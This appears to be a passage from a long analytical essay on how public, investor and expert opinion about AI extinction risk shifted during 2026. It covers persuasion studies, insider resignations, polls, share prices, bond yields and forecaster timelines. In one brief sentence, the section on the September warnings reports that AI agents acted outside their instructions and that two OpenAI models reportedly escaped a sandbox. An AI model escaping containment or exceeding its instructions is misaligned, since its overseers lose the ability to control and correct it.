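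This is good evidence that extinction stories don't make individual readers dismiss other harms, but weaker evidence about whether the stories crowd those harms out of public debate. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Agenda-setting concerns which issues people think about, and Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested what people think about each danger. A control group that read unrelated headlines would also have shown whether some of the effect came from reading about AI at all.

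Longer, more personal persuasion seems to have a larger effect, though the evidence is less rigorous. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares how likely the audience thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded "largely unimpeded".

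Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, but because there were only seven broad brackets, a small shift in opinion could move the median that far. Overall, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
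|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense if newcomers were hearing new arguments and experts were not. But Kestin and Soares asked about previous exposure only after the event. People whose views had just changed may have concluded that they had known little before, which would produce part of the same pattern. The expert row is also based on only two people.

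Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who attend an evening lecture with that title are probably more open to its message than most. The study had no comparison group, and some attendees may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker, whose persuasiveness the study measured, was also one of its two authors.

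Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 favoring the hypothesis that people who changed their estimate were more likely to raise it than lower it, over the hypothesis that they were equally likely to do either. This is strong evidence that the audience's answers rose, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

Researchers didn't survey the participants in either study again, so we don't know how long the effects lasted. Research on other subjects has found both short-lived and lasting effects. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized where and when a Texas governor's campaign ran television advertisements, and reported in 2011 that the effect on voters was strong but mostly gone within a week or two. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that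 the reduction lasted at least two months. A headline about AI is more like an advertisement, while an hour of questions and answers is closer to a conversation. If that comparison holds, the effect of a brief burst of headlines should fade faster than that of the Harvard talk, but researchers would need to survey the same people again to know.

### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings that month followed a summer of reports about AI agents acting outside their instructions. In July, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed the letter about "deliberately pacing" development. Lichtenberg notes that the signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

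On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), the 27-year-old had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

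Attention certainly rose. By Lichtenberg's figures, Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. These figures cover different periods, and they count views, so many people will have been counted more than once. Seeing the post also doesn't imply agreement, so the view count doesn't support Lichtenberg's description of "over 100 million accounts" declaring that extinction is now an acceptable subject.

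Politicians also responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

One of Lichtenberg's two explanations for the difference in reach is that anger about data centers had already made people receptive. Sharma resigned just as majorities were turning against data centers, and Coxon resigned after months of local disputes. Annenberg's panel casts some doubt on this explanation, because opposition to data centers rose sharply between spring and summer while expectations about AI's overall impact barely changed. The anger may still have made people more willing to share bad news about AI companies without changing what they believed about AI itself.

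The other explanation is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time someone repeats it. Luck or an algorithm may give an early post enough views that its popularity attracts more attention. True and false claims can both spread this way, so Coxon's post isn't stronger evidence than Leike's just because it got about 17 times as many views.

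The polls that followed are less informative than their number suggests, because high levels of worry alone don't show that opinion changed. Politico's pollster began its survey five days after the post. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Britain, YouGov described the public as "increasingly worried" after that week's warnings.

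The best comparison with earlier polling shows no rise in concern. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. If the second survey was about as precise as the first, the margin of error for the change is 4.7 points, so the results are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three. The large increase came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% and the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. That period included GPT-5's disappointing release but no resignation that reached an audience anything like Coxon's. Had the earlier trend continued, about 61% would have expected more harm than good by September.

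The question is about daily life, so it can't show whether fear of extinction rose, but it is a useful comparison. Because the answers didn't change, any rise in concern about extinction between March and September is unlikely to have come from people becoming more negative about AI in general.

It is less certain that there was such a rise. The most suggestive figure is the 61% of liberals who were concerned about AI ending humanity in September, but YouGov compares it with 2023, so it doesn't show when concern rose. The two parties were still close in YouGov's spring survey, so some of the rise probably came after that, though it could have begun with the reports about AI agents that summer. Conservatives' concern had hardly changed since 2023, despite Cruz's remark. If people simply followed politicians on their own side, his alarm should have moved some of them. Perhaps few heard it,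 or one senator had less influence than an administration that had spent a year dismissing "doomers".

The September episode fits agenda-setting well among politicians, who began talking about a danger that researchers had described for years. Repeating the poll that Jain reported in June would test whether it also fits the public. Only 6% of voters then named AI among their top two issues. If that share rose sharply while the share who thought extinction likely stayed near 27%, it would suggest that the warnings had made an existing belief more salient.

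### Are warnings from insiders evidence?

A warning from someone inside an AI company can be evidence about the risk because insiders see unreleased models and know how seriously their employer takes safety. Coxon's warning is more credible because he built models rather than working on a safety team, so his employers probably hadn't hired him for being worried. He also left while Anthropic was considering a stock-market listing, although how much money he gave up depends on the shares he had already earned.

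The main weakness is selection. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and that, in a low-risk world, one in a thousand resigns each year with a public warning. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is then 95%. If the rate is three times as high in a high-risk world, the chance is nearly 100%. News that at least one employee resigned with a warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. If a researcher had picked one employee at random and that person had then done so, the ratio would be 3. The number of people who speak out is more informative than the fact that someone did, so the July letter is better evidence in one respect. But its request was mild enough that people with very different estimates of the risk could have signed it.

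Hubinger's intervention was stronger evidence than another signature would have been, because he spoke against his employer's interests while still depending on it for his job. He was also well placed to know whether Anthropic had a concrete plan for controlling superintelligence, and he said it did not. His estimate of more than 10% is harder to use as evidence. People who choose to work on AI safety tend to be worried before they start, so what matters most is how far his estimate had changed since he began seeing Anthropic's models. He also supported Coxon's claim less closely than it appeared. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or within about four years, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years.

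Marks, Benton and Hubinger worked at the same company and probably relied on much of the same information. Their three statements are therefore stronger evidence than one statement, but much weaker than three independent ones.

A different objection is that such warnings help sell AI. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), by a professor of communication, argues that companies seeking enormous valuations need investors to believe their product is enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not".

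That is a reasonable argument about the effects of a warning but a weaker one about whether to believe it, and Serazio accepts that the risks can be real. A chief executive preparing to sell shares might talk up the dangers whether or not they were high, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Serazio treats Coxon and Amodei together, but that motive is less plausible for Coxon, who had given up his job at the company whose product he was supposedly promoting.

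Serazio's own research also gives some reason to doubt that warnings of danger attract customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If companies thought that talk of extinction attracted customers, at least a few might have used it in their commercials. Investors, however, may take a warning as proof that the technology is powerful. But warnings also create political problems for companies. In September's Quinnipiac poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these delayed development.

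Anonymous surveys of AI company staff would avoid many of these problems. If an outside organization asked a random sample of employees for their estimates of AI risk every few months, nobody would need to resign to be counted, and no one could gain publicity or customers from their answer. If the estimates rose soon after staff began using a new internal model, and before the public knew about it, that would be much stronger evidence than the number of views a public warning gets.

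## Whether opinion follows share prices, funding and stock listings

Ten weeks after Coxon's warning spread, the company he had left sold shares in the largest stock-market listing ever. Some buyers presumably disbelieved him, but others may have agreed and bought anyway, because a share can make money for years before any catastrophe. A person can therefore be optimistic about the market and still worry about AI risk. To show that market mood drives opinion, a researcher would have to measure the two separately and explain how money would change what people say.

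### Measuring market mood

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share indexes for AI and chip companies | The value investors put on future profits, day by day | Private companies, the reason for a change, and any danger that doesn't affect profits |
| Fund-manager surveys | What professional investors say they expect and fear | Small investors, and whether managers trade on their answers |
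| Venture funding | Willingness to back young companies | Recent changes of mood, since investors negotiate deals for months |
| Searches for "AI bubble" | Public attention to the idea of a crash | Whether the people searching believe it |

The same index can show a boom or a slump, depending on the starting date. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, reported that at the end of November 2026 the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, was 35.5% below its June record but up 33% for the year. The choice of company matters as much. Nvidia's shares fell 25% that month, while shares of Broadcom, another large chip company, fell less than 1%.

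Fund-manager surveys ask investors directly what worries them. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey, 45% of about 200 managers named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage to markets. Those managers feared losing money on AI, which is compatible with any view of whether AI is dangerous. Venture funding totals depend heavily on a few deals. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in a round announced in March 2025, enough to make investors seem euphoric for the whole quarter.

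With this many measures available, a writer can usually find one that changed direction at a time that fits the shift in opinion. A writer can guard against this by choosing the measure and the starting date before looking at what happened to opinion.

### How money could change what people say

A financial stake can affect how people read evidence as well as what they say in public. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate a settlement in a mock lawsuit, one as plaintiff and one as defendant. 28% of pairs failed to agree when they knew their roles before reading the case materials, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. If the same bias affects views of AI, people who already own AI shares when they first read about extinction risk will find the arguments less convincing than people who buy them afterwards.

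But financial stakes don't determine what people say. Anthropic co-founders signed the July 2026 letter, and Hubinger backed Coxon two months before the company's stock listing. They probably all stood to lose money if investors became alarmed.

A company about to list also has to win over investors, which could lead it to play down AI's risks or to stress them. The executives' softer talk about jobs in spring 2026 came when both OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to go public. But US law requires a company to disclose material risks in its prospectus, the document describing the shares on sale, and shareholders can sue if it leaves one out. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the risks in Anthropic's prospectus began with "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers would want that warning even if the company thought the risk remote,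 so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. It does count against the idea that a listing makes a company stop mentioning extinction.

Political spending grew quickly before the 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), launched in late August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. By February 2026 Meta had set aside about $65 million for state elections. But the industry was divided, and that month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors regulating AI.

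These sums are evidence of motive, but there is little sign that they changed public opinion about AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill, and an early advertisement attacked him over his past work for the software company Palantir and its ties to immigration enforcement. An advertisement like that may change who writes AI laws without changing anyone's view of AI. In November, midterm voters backed limits on data centers despite the industry's spending. The committee's spending also cannot explain why Sacks declared the doomers wrong in August 2025, since the committee launched about two weeks later, but its donors' interests and Sacks's connections to investors already existed.

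People can also treat prices as evidence about the technology. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if AGI were about to transform the world, for good or ill, interest rates would be high and companies that AGI could replace would be cheap, so investors must think such a change unlikely. Such arguments fail when prices move for reasons unrelated to the technology, as many did in autumn 2026.

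### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares fell a long way that autumn, but the date when the fall began depends on the measure.

| Measure | Peak | Fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 22 June | 35.5% by 30 November, most of it in October and November |
| Nasdaq Composite | 6 October | 17.9% by 20 November |
| Nvidia | 6 October | 47.5% by 20 November |
| Anthropic | 19 November | 36% by 25 November, then a new record on 3 December |

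The broader market fell less and recovered sooner. Jamaica Gleaner's *Rising tech stocks help Wall Street trim its big November loss* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was more than 11% below its record at the worst point and about 6% below it on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, was still up 7.2% for the year.

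The worst day for chip shares was probably 5 November, when the semiconductor index lost 12.25%, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). Public opinion was part of the cause. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that investors feared the Democrats' midterm victory and the unpopularity of data centers would stall construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the fall in AI shares as the cause of the public's growing hostility to AI in this case.

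Investors had other reasons to sell. US interest rates had risen in late summer, which made it more expensive to borrow for data centers, and the cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, reached a record. None of these reasons implies that AI had proved weak or harmless. One fund manager quoted by The Korea Times described the market as "moving from the promise of AI to the price of AI", but he had no doubt that AI would transform the world.

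Anthropic's shares show how quickly a verdict based on prices can go out of date. The company sold them at $83, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, 19 November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). They then fell with the rest of the sector, and Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reported that they were below the listing price by 24 November. Sina's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a close of $121.04 on 3 December, a rise of 64% in eight days. Articles based on the share price could have reported that investors were losing faith in AI on the first of those dates and gaining it on the second.

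Part of the swing happened because few of the company's shares were available to trade, Sina notes, so a modest number of buyers or sellers could move the price a long way. Even after the early falls, investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). They would not have paid that much if they thought the technology had failed.

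AI's capabilities kept advancing in the meantime, and at least once an AI company's share price rose amid alarming news. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares reached $123.18 on 3 December, as investors considered a statement from US agencies that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. The need for such reassurance suggests that the technology had not failed. News that AI may be able to break codes should raise estimates of the risk from misuse, yet investors still paid more for shares in an AI company.

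The autumn counts against some versions of the mood explanation more than others:

- **Falling prices make people dismiss AI's dangers.** This version does badly. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in two months, but the doubts that investors expressed were about costs, debt and building permits, and there was no obvious counterpart to the declarations of August 2025.
- **Rising prices calm the public.** In September, less than a month before the Nasdaq's record, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A boom in share prices evidently doesn't reassure most people, though it could still have kept concern a little lower than it would otherwise have been.
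- **Prices influence only people with money in AI.** This version survives, because the polls say little about investors and executives. Testing it would require statements about AI risk by the same people before and after 6 October.

The latest results from the long-running surveys of the public come from before 6 October, so they show that concern about AI was high when the sell-off began, but not how the sell-off affected it. The November votes are a poor substitute because opinion on data centers can change without a change in opinion on AI's overall impact, as happened in Annenberg's panel.

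### Why share prices reveal little about extinction

Two days after Coxon's post, Axios reported that the warnings had not worried AI investors much (Peck, 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings company S&P, said that whether a company might end civilization "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger could help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to spend more on AI to defend themselves. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an operational failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

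The article quotes four people, two of them analysts describing what investors care about, so it doesn't measure how common these views are. One of the four, Paul Kedrosky, said investors were "all over the map". Some of them feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a share of the company. But that fear is also about money, and the general finding is plausible because investors have little reason to price in extinction even if they believe in it.

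Suppose someone is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2040. That person could reasonably buy Nvidia shares now and sell them in 2030 to pay for a good final decade. Betting against AI companies would not protect them, because nobody would be alive to collect. Extinction would also destroy the value of every other investment, so expecting it is no reason to prefer a government bond or a house to an AI share.

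Andrews and Farboodi (2026) formalize this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. If two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors believe about scenarios in which money still has value. A small effect on AI shares could remain, because the scenarios in which AI kills everyone are probably ones in which AI companies would otherwise have become very rich. Leaving those scenarios out makes the shares slightly less attractive. This effect would be too small to detect among the swings of November 2026.

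Prices are more informative about harms that investors would survive. Mass job loss would change wages, profits and taxes, and a disaster caused by misuse could bring lawsuits and new laws. A fall in AI shares after such a disaster would be some evidence that investors expect more trouble of the same kind.

### Interest rates and bond yields

Interest rates are a better place to look for beliefs about extinction, because they reflect how much people value having money later. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that either extreme outcome of AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save today. If they expect to be dead, they also have less reason to save. In both cases borrowers must offer more to attract lenders. A standard approximation is

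real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of extinction − allowance for uncertainty

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. Economists often set it at about 2.

Chow and colleagues compared countries to test the link between real interest rates and growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, medium-term real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth and where growth turned out to be faster. Earlier studies, which often used short-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative link. In a January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term real rates that markets did not expect either kind of transformative AI within 30 years.

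That conclusion is stronger for explosive growth than for extinction. With γ at 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year would add 16 percentage points to real rates, which would be obvious. A 10% chance of extinction by 2040 would add only about 0.75 points. Inflation fears, government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates by that much. For example, US rates rose in late summer 2026, around the time of the insiders' warnings, but it would be rash to attribute the increase to Coxon.

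The argument also assumes that people who expect extinction will save less, and that together they have enough money to move the market. Hinton's remark that he did not emotionally believe his own warnings suggests that many would not save less. Even a clear rise in interest rates would not show that investors feared extinction, because it could equally mean that they expected AI to make everyone rich.

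Andrews and Farboodi study how interest rates change around specific dates, so they don't have to explain the level of rates. The 2026 revision of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on US government bonds, the annual return buyers receive, for 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each date. They then repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce changes as large.

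Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In the 15-day window, after correction for the number of bonds tested, a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A different test, which shifts the whole series of yields forward or back while keeping the release dates fixed, gives 8%. In the 30-day window, the two tests give 13% and 15%. This is moderate evidence that bond markets react to AI news. The evidence is stronger because Andrews and Farboodi had already found falling yields in a 2025 version of the paper limited to releases in 2023 and 2024, and the pattern lasted when they added more than a dozen releases from 2025.

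The study used forecasts from Metaculus, a platform where people predict when the first general AI system will appear, to find out what kind of news mattered. The median predicted date moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that suggested faster progress.

If faster progress had made investors expect either a boom or extinction, yields should have risen. In the simplest version of the model, the average fall in yields means that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by 0.098 points. The second reading is hard to take literally, because if the effects lasted and added up, 30 releases would have cut that annual chance by 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start out believing the annual chance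 was at least that high, which comes to about 60% over 30 years.

Other economists have suggested reasons why yields could fall even when investors expect AI to speed up growth. The gains may go mostly to shareholders, so the people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer. Or the gains may go to wealthy people who save a lot, partly in bonds. Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author propose a third explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (thetwocents). If AI raises growth and tax revenue, the US government becomes more likely to repay its debts in full, so investors accept a lower return on its bonds.

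*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Either bond investors distinguish between kinds of AI progress, or the result depends on which releases a researcher counts. It is hard to tell which with samples this small.

The bond data also can't show how investors reacted to GPT-5 alone, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier and the windows around the two releases almost coincide.

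Investment spending suggests optimism about growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025, which forecasters expected to roughly double in 2026. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so their leaders presumably expect a productivity boom. But a company may also overspend because it fears falling behind a rival, and its leaders can build data centers while thinking that AI might eventually kill everyone. Anthropic, for example, warned of existential risk in the prospectus it used to seek money from investors to build more AI.

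### Too few cycles for a correlation

AI shares have had perhaps four or five large falls since ChatGPT's launch, and not all of them were about AI. The fall of April 2025, for example, followed President Trump's announcement of new tariffs. If doom-skeptical sentiment had no connection with prices and was equally likely to rise or drop during each fall, it would still move the same way in all of four falls one time in eight. It would take at least six falls, with sentiment moving the same way in every one, to bring that probability below the usual 5% threshold.

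Monthly data seem to solve the problem by providing 49 data points between November 2022 and November 2026. But share prices and opinion both change slowly, so each month mostly repeats the one before. If the correlation between one month and the next is 0.9 in both series, the 49 months contain about as much information as five independent observations:

49 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 5

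A correlation between prices and opinion of 0.28 would be statistically significant with 49 independent observations, but with only five it would have to reach 0.88. Two series that both rise steadily for four years can also be highly correlated without affecting each other.

In public surveys, concern about AI has both risen and fallen while share prices were rising. Between November 2023 and late 2024, the Nasdaq rose by more than a third, and concern about extinction in YouGov's polls fell by seven points. Between March and June 2025, the Nasdaq rose again, but concern rose by six points. A writer who looked at only one of these periods could conclude that rising markets reduce concern or that they increase it, depending on the period.

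Share price falls unrelated to AI's dangers would make a better test than more months of the same data. If the chief executive of a large AI chipmaker resigned over a scandal, for example, investors would have a new reason to be gloomy but would learn nothing about whether people can control AI. If a panel survey asked the same people to estimate AI risk just before and just after the resignation, and only those who owned AI shares changed their answers, market mood would be the most likely cause.

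## How expert forecasts moved over the same years

On 10 November 2026, while AI shares were falling, a small group of forecasters announced that they expected AI to overtake human AI researchers in 2027, earlier than any of them had forecast in August. Dated forecasts are a useful check on talk about AI risk because other people can see when a forecaster moves a date from 2029 to 2027 and can eventually score the forecast, whereas an executive can sound calmer without saying what has become less likely. If reassuring evidence is making people more skeptical of AI doom, those who follow the evidence closely should lower their estimates at about the same time. If their estimates stay the same or rise, commercial interest, attention or market mood becomes a better explanation for the talk.

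### When powerful AI arrives and how dangerous it would be

Most published forecasts concern timing, or when AI will reach some level of ability. Conditional risk is the chance of catastrophe if AI does reach that level. A disappointing year can change a forecaster's view of timing a good deal and leave conditional risk exactly where it was, as in this invented example:

| Estimate | Before a slow year | After it |
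|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives by 2035 | 60% | 40% |
| Powerful AI arrives by 2100 | 95% | 95% |
| Conditional risk | 10% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2035 | 6% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

This forecaster's estimate of the risk from AI that arrives by 2035 has fallen by a third, but their estimate of the risk over the century hasn't changed. They could honestly say in the same interview that they were wrong about the pace and are as worried as ever.

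A delay may also make AI safer, if researchers use the extra years well. Suppose conditional risk is 10% for powerful AI that arrives by 2035 and 8% for AI that arrives later. The same slow year then lowers the risk over the century from 8.8% to 8.4%, a much smaller improvement than readers would expect from a headline about vanished timelines.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, asking many of the same questions each time. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* ran from June to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and had 738 participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the October 2023 survey, which grew to 2,778 participants because AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two.

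| Researchers' answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds that machines can outperform humans at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that all occupations can be fully automated | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 5% |

The forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about 14 months, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Concern about AI among the American public jumped over much of the same period, so in 2023 the public and the researchers were at least reacting in the same direction. But the researchers' median estimate of the danger did not change.

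The steady 5% median is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks. Fewer than 200 people answered the question in 2022, because AI Impacts gave different questions to different participants. People also favor round numbers, so many of them could revise their estimates without shifting the median. Kestin and Soares note that the 2023 version had 1,321 answers with a mean of 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave much higher figures.

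Wording affects these answers more than a year of news does. Researchers expected all occupations to be automated 69 years after machines could do every task better than people, though such machines could presumably do every job. In both surveys, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% from AI of any kind, but 10% from humans' inability to control AI. One person could not consistently give both answers, because the first risk includes the second, but different people answered the two questions.

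The newest survey in the series dates from December 2024 and had over 1,000 participants. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the median participant thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, so the forecast looks about 28 years too late. The milestone is a very clear one, because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each solution. The survey ended eight months before GPT-5's release, so the series doesn't cover researchers' reactions to either of the later skeptical turns.

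### A tournament and a standing panel

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether people who disagree about existential risk would converge if they argued long enough (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). For four months, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts alone and in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. They hardly converged. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

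By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. It found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, and clearly better than educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6%. That result favors the experts' judgment by almost 4 to 1, but it is only one of the 38 questions.

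In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, due to run for three years. It surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. By the institute's count, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 41 of them professors. The experts' forecasts vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century".

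Each wave has had its own topic. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the fourth, on how much AI will speed up AI development. In the eighth, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked the panel when AGI will arrive and, for the first time, repeated an earlier question, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Like Annenberg's two rounds of interviews, the repeated question shows whether individuals changed their minds.

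Even this careful panel's results were misreported at first. For one early question about the speed of progress, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for reality, but the first report presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two can differ a lot, since someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 20% of colleagues to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers noticed the error.

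### The AI Futures Project's updates

The forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 belong to the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Its forecasts are much earlier than most experts', so the dates themselves are weak evidence of what experts in general think. Changes in the dates are more useful, because the group publishes dates, ranges and reasons every few months.

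After the scenario came out, the group first moved its dates later, then moved them earlier three times in 2026. The April and August updates concern an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using it for coding. The November update concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", defined the same way but with human researchers and research in place of software engineers and coding. Each range in brackets has an 80% chance of containing the date.

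| Update | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) |
| | | Brendan Halstead: January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
| | | Eli Lifland: January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

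*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) traces the April change to specific inputs. Kokotajlo had assumed that the length of software task AI can complete doubles every 5.5 months, but new measurements persuaded him that four months was closer. He had also thought an automated coder must handle tasks that take a human three years, and he cut this to one year because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change depends more on his impression of the model than the first, which rests on published data.

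In August the group added a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If the speedup is now 2, and the amount above 1 doubles every d months, then the wait until it reaches 20 is

d × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25 × d months

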